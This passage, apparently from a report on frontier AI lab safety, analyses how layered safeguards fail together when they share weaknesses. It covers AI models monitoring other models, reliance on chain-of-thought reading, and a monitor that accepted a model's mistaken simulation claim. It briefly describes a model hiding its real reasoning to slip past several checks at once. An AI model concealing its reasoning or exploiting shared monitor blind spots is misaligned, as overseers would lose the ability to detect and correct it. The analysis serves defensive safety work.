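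Anthropic also said in August that it did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi suggests that the model may be too dangerous to release, but also that Anthropic may have built it specifically for internal work, so the decision was not necessarily a response to the higher risk. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily, including for writing software and generating training data. Withholding the model prevents outsiders from misusing it, but several of the pathways Anthropic worries about most begin inside the company.

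### Why the number of layers can mislead

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of dangerous cases. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of those cases get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 2% of cases defeat all three layers for the same reason, such as a disguise that none of them detects. Each layer still misses 10% of cases overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the others. If the layers fail independently on those other cases, all three miss about 0.05% of them. Adding the 2% gives a joint failure rate of about 2.05%, roughly 20 times the rate if all failures were independent.

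The next table adds a fourth layer that also misses 10% of cases and has the same blind spot as the others.

| Cases that defeat every layer | Three layers miss | Four layers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent failures) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 2% | 2.05% | 2.00% |

If the layers share a weakness in 2% of cases, adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely lowers the joint failure rate. Halving the share of cases with that weakness would help far more. So would adding a fourth layer that fails for unrelated reasons, which would reduce the joint failure rate from 2.05% to about 0.2%.

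Testing each layer separately would not reveal the shared weakness, because each layer misses 10% of dangerous cases either way. A lab has to run the same attacks against all the layers together. In 1,000 dangerous cases, it should expect all the layers to miss about one if they fail independently and about 20 if they share the weakness.

Dung and Mai (2025) analyzed seven alignment techniques and seven ways they can fail. They argued that, in general, combining techniques gives a lab less protection the more their failures overlap. This is a reason not to treat layers as independent, but using several can still help. In the example, three layers with a shared weakness miss only about a fifth as many cases as one.

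### Weaknesses the layers share

Labs often use one AI model to check another, and the two may make the same mistakes. For its February report, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 check its training exercises for anything that might encourage a model to seek power. None of the exercises it managed to grade scored above 18 out of 100. Claude models also monitor Anthropic's internal agents and help to review code. If these models all fail to recognise the same kind of dangerous behaviour, all three checks could miss it. This happened on a small scale when Anthropic's new offline monitors accepted Mythos 5's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation.

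OpenAI is moving in the same direction and expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This would let its defences improve along with the models they guard against. It would also make containment, which now depends partly on ordinary network barriers, more dependent on the alignment of the models that maintain it.

A second shared weakness is reliance on the chain of thought. Labs read it to assess alignment, test for covert abilities and monitor models at work, so a model that left out its real reasons could undermine all three. Layers that use different evidence would help. For example, OpenAI's newer internal monitoring begins with classifiers that read the model's activations for every token it produces, which may reveal something that the written reasoning omits. Possible problems then go to more powerful automated investigators.

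Layers can also share an assumption about what an attack will look like. Anthropic aims its classifiers, offline monitoring and bug bounty at particular routes to a weapon, and admits that its protection is lower against others. Someone who took an unexpected route might get past the classifiers without a jailbreak, and bug bounty participants would not have been looking for it either.

Finally, some shared causes of failure have nothing to do with AI. A single setting disabled both the biology classifiers and their log on the contractors' platforms, and mistakes in tests run with one supplier exposed models from several labs to the internet. A better classifier or a better-aligned model would not have corrected either problem, but configuration checks could have, if they did not rely on the same setting or supplier.
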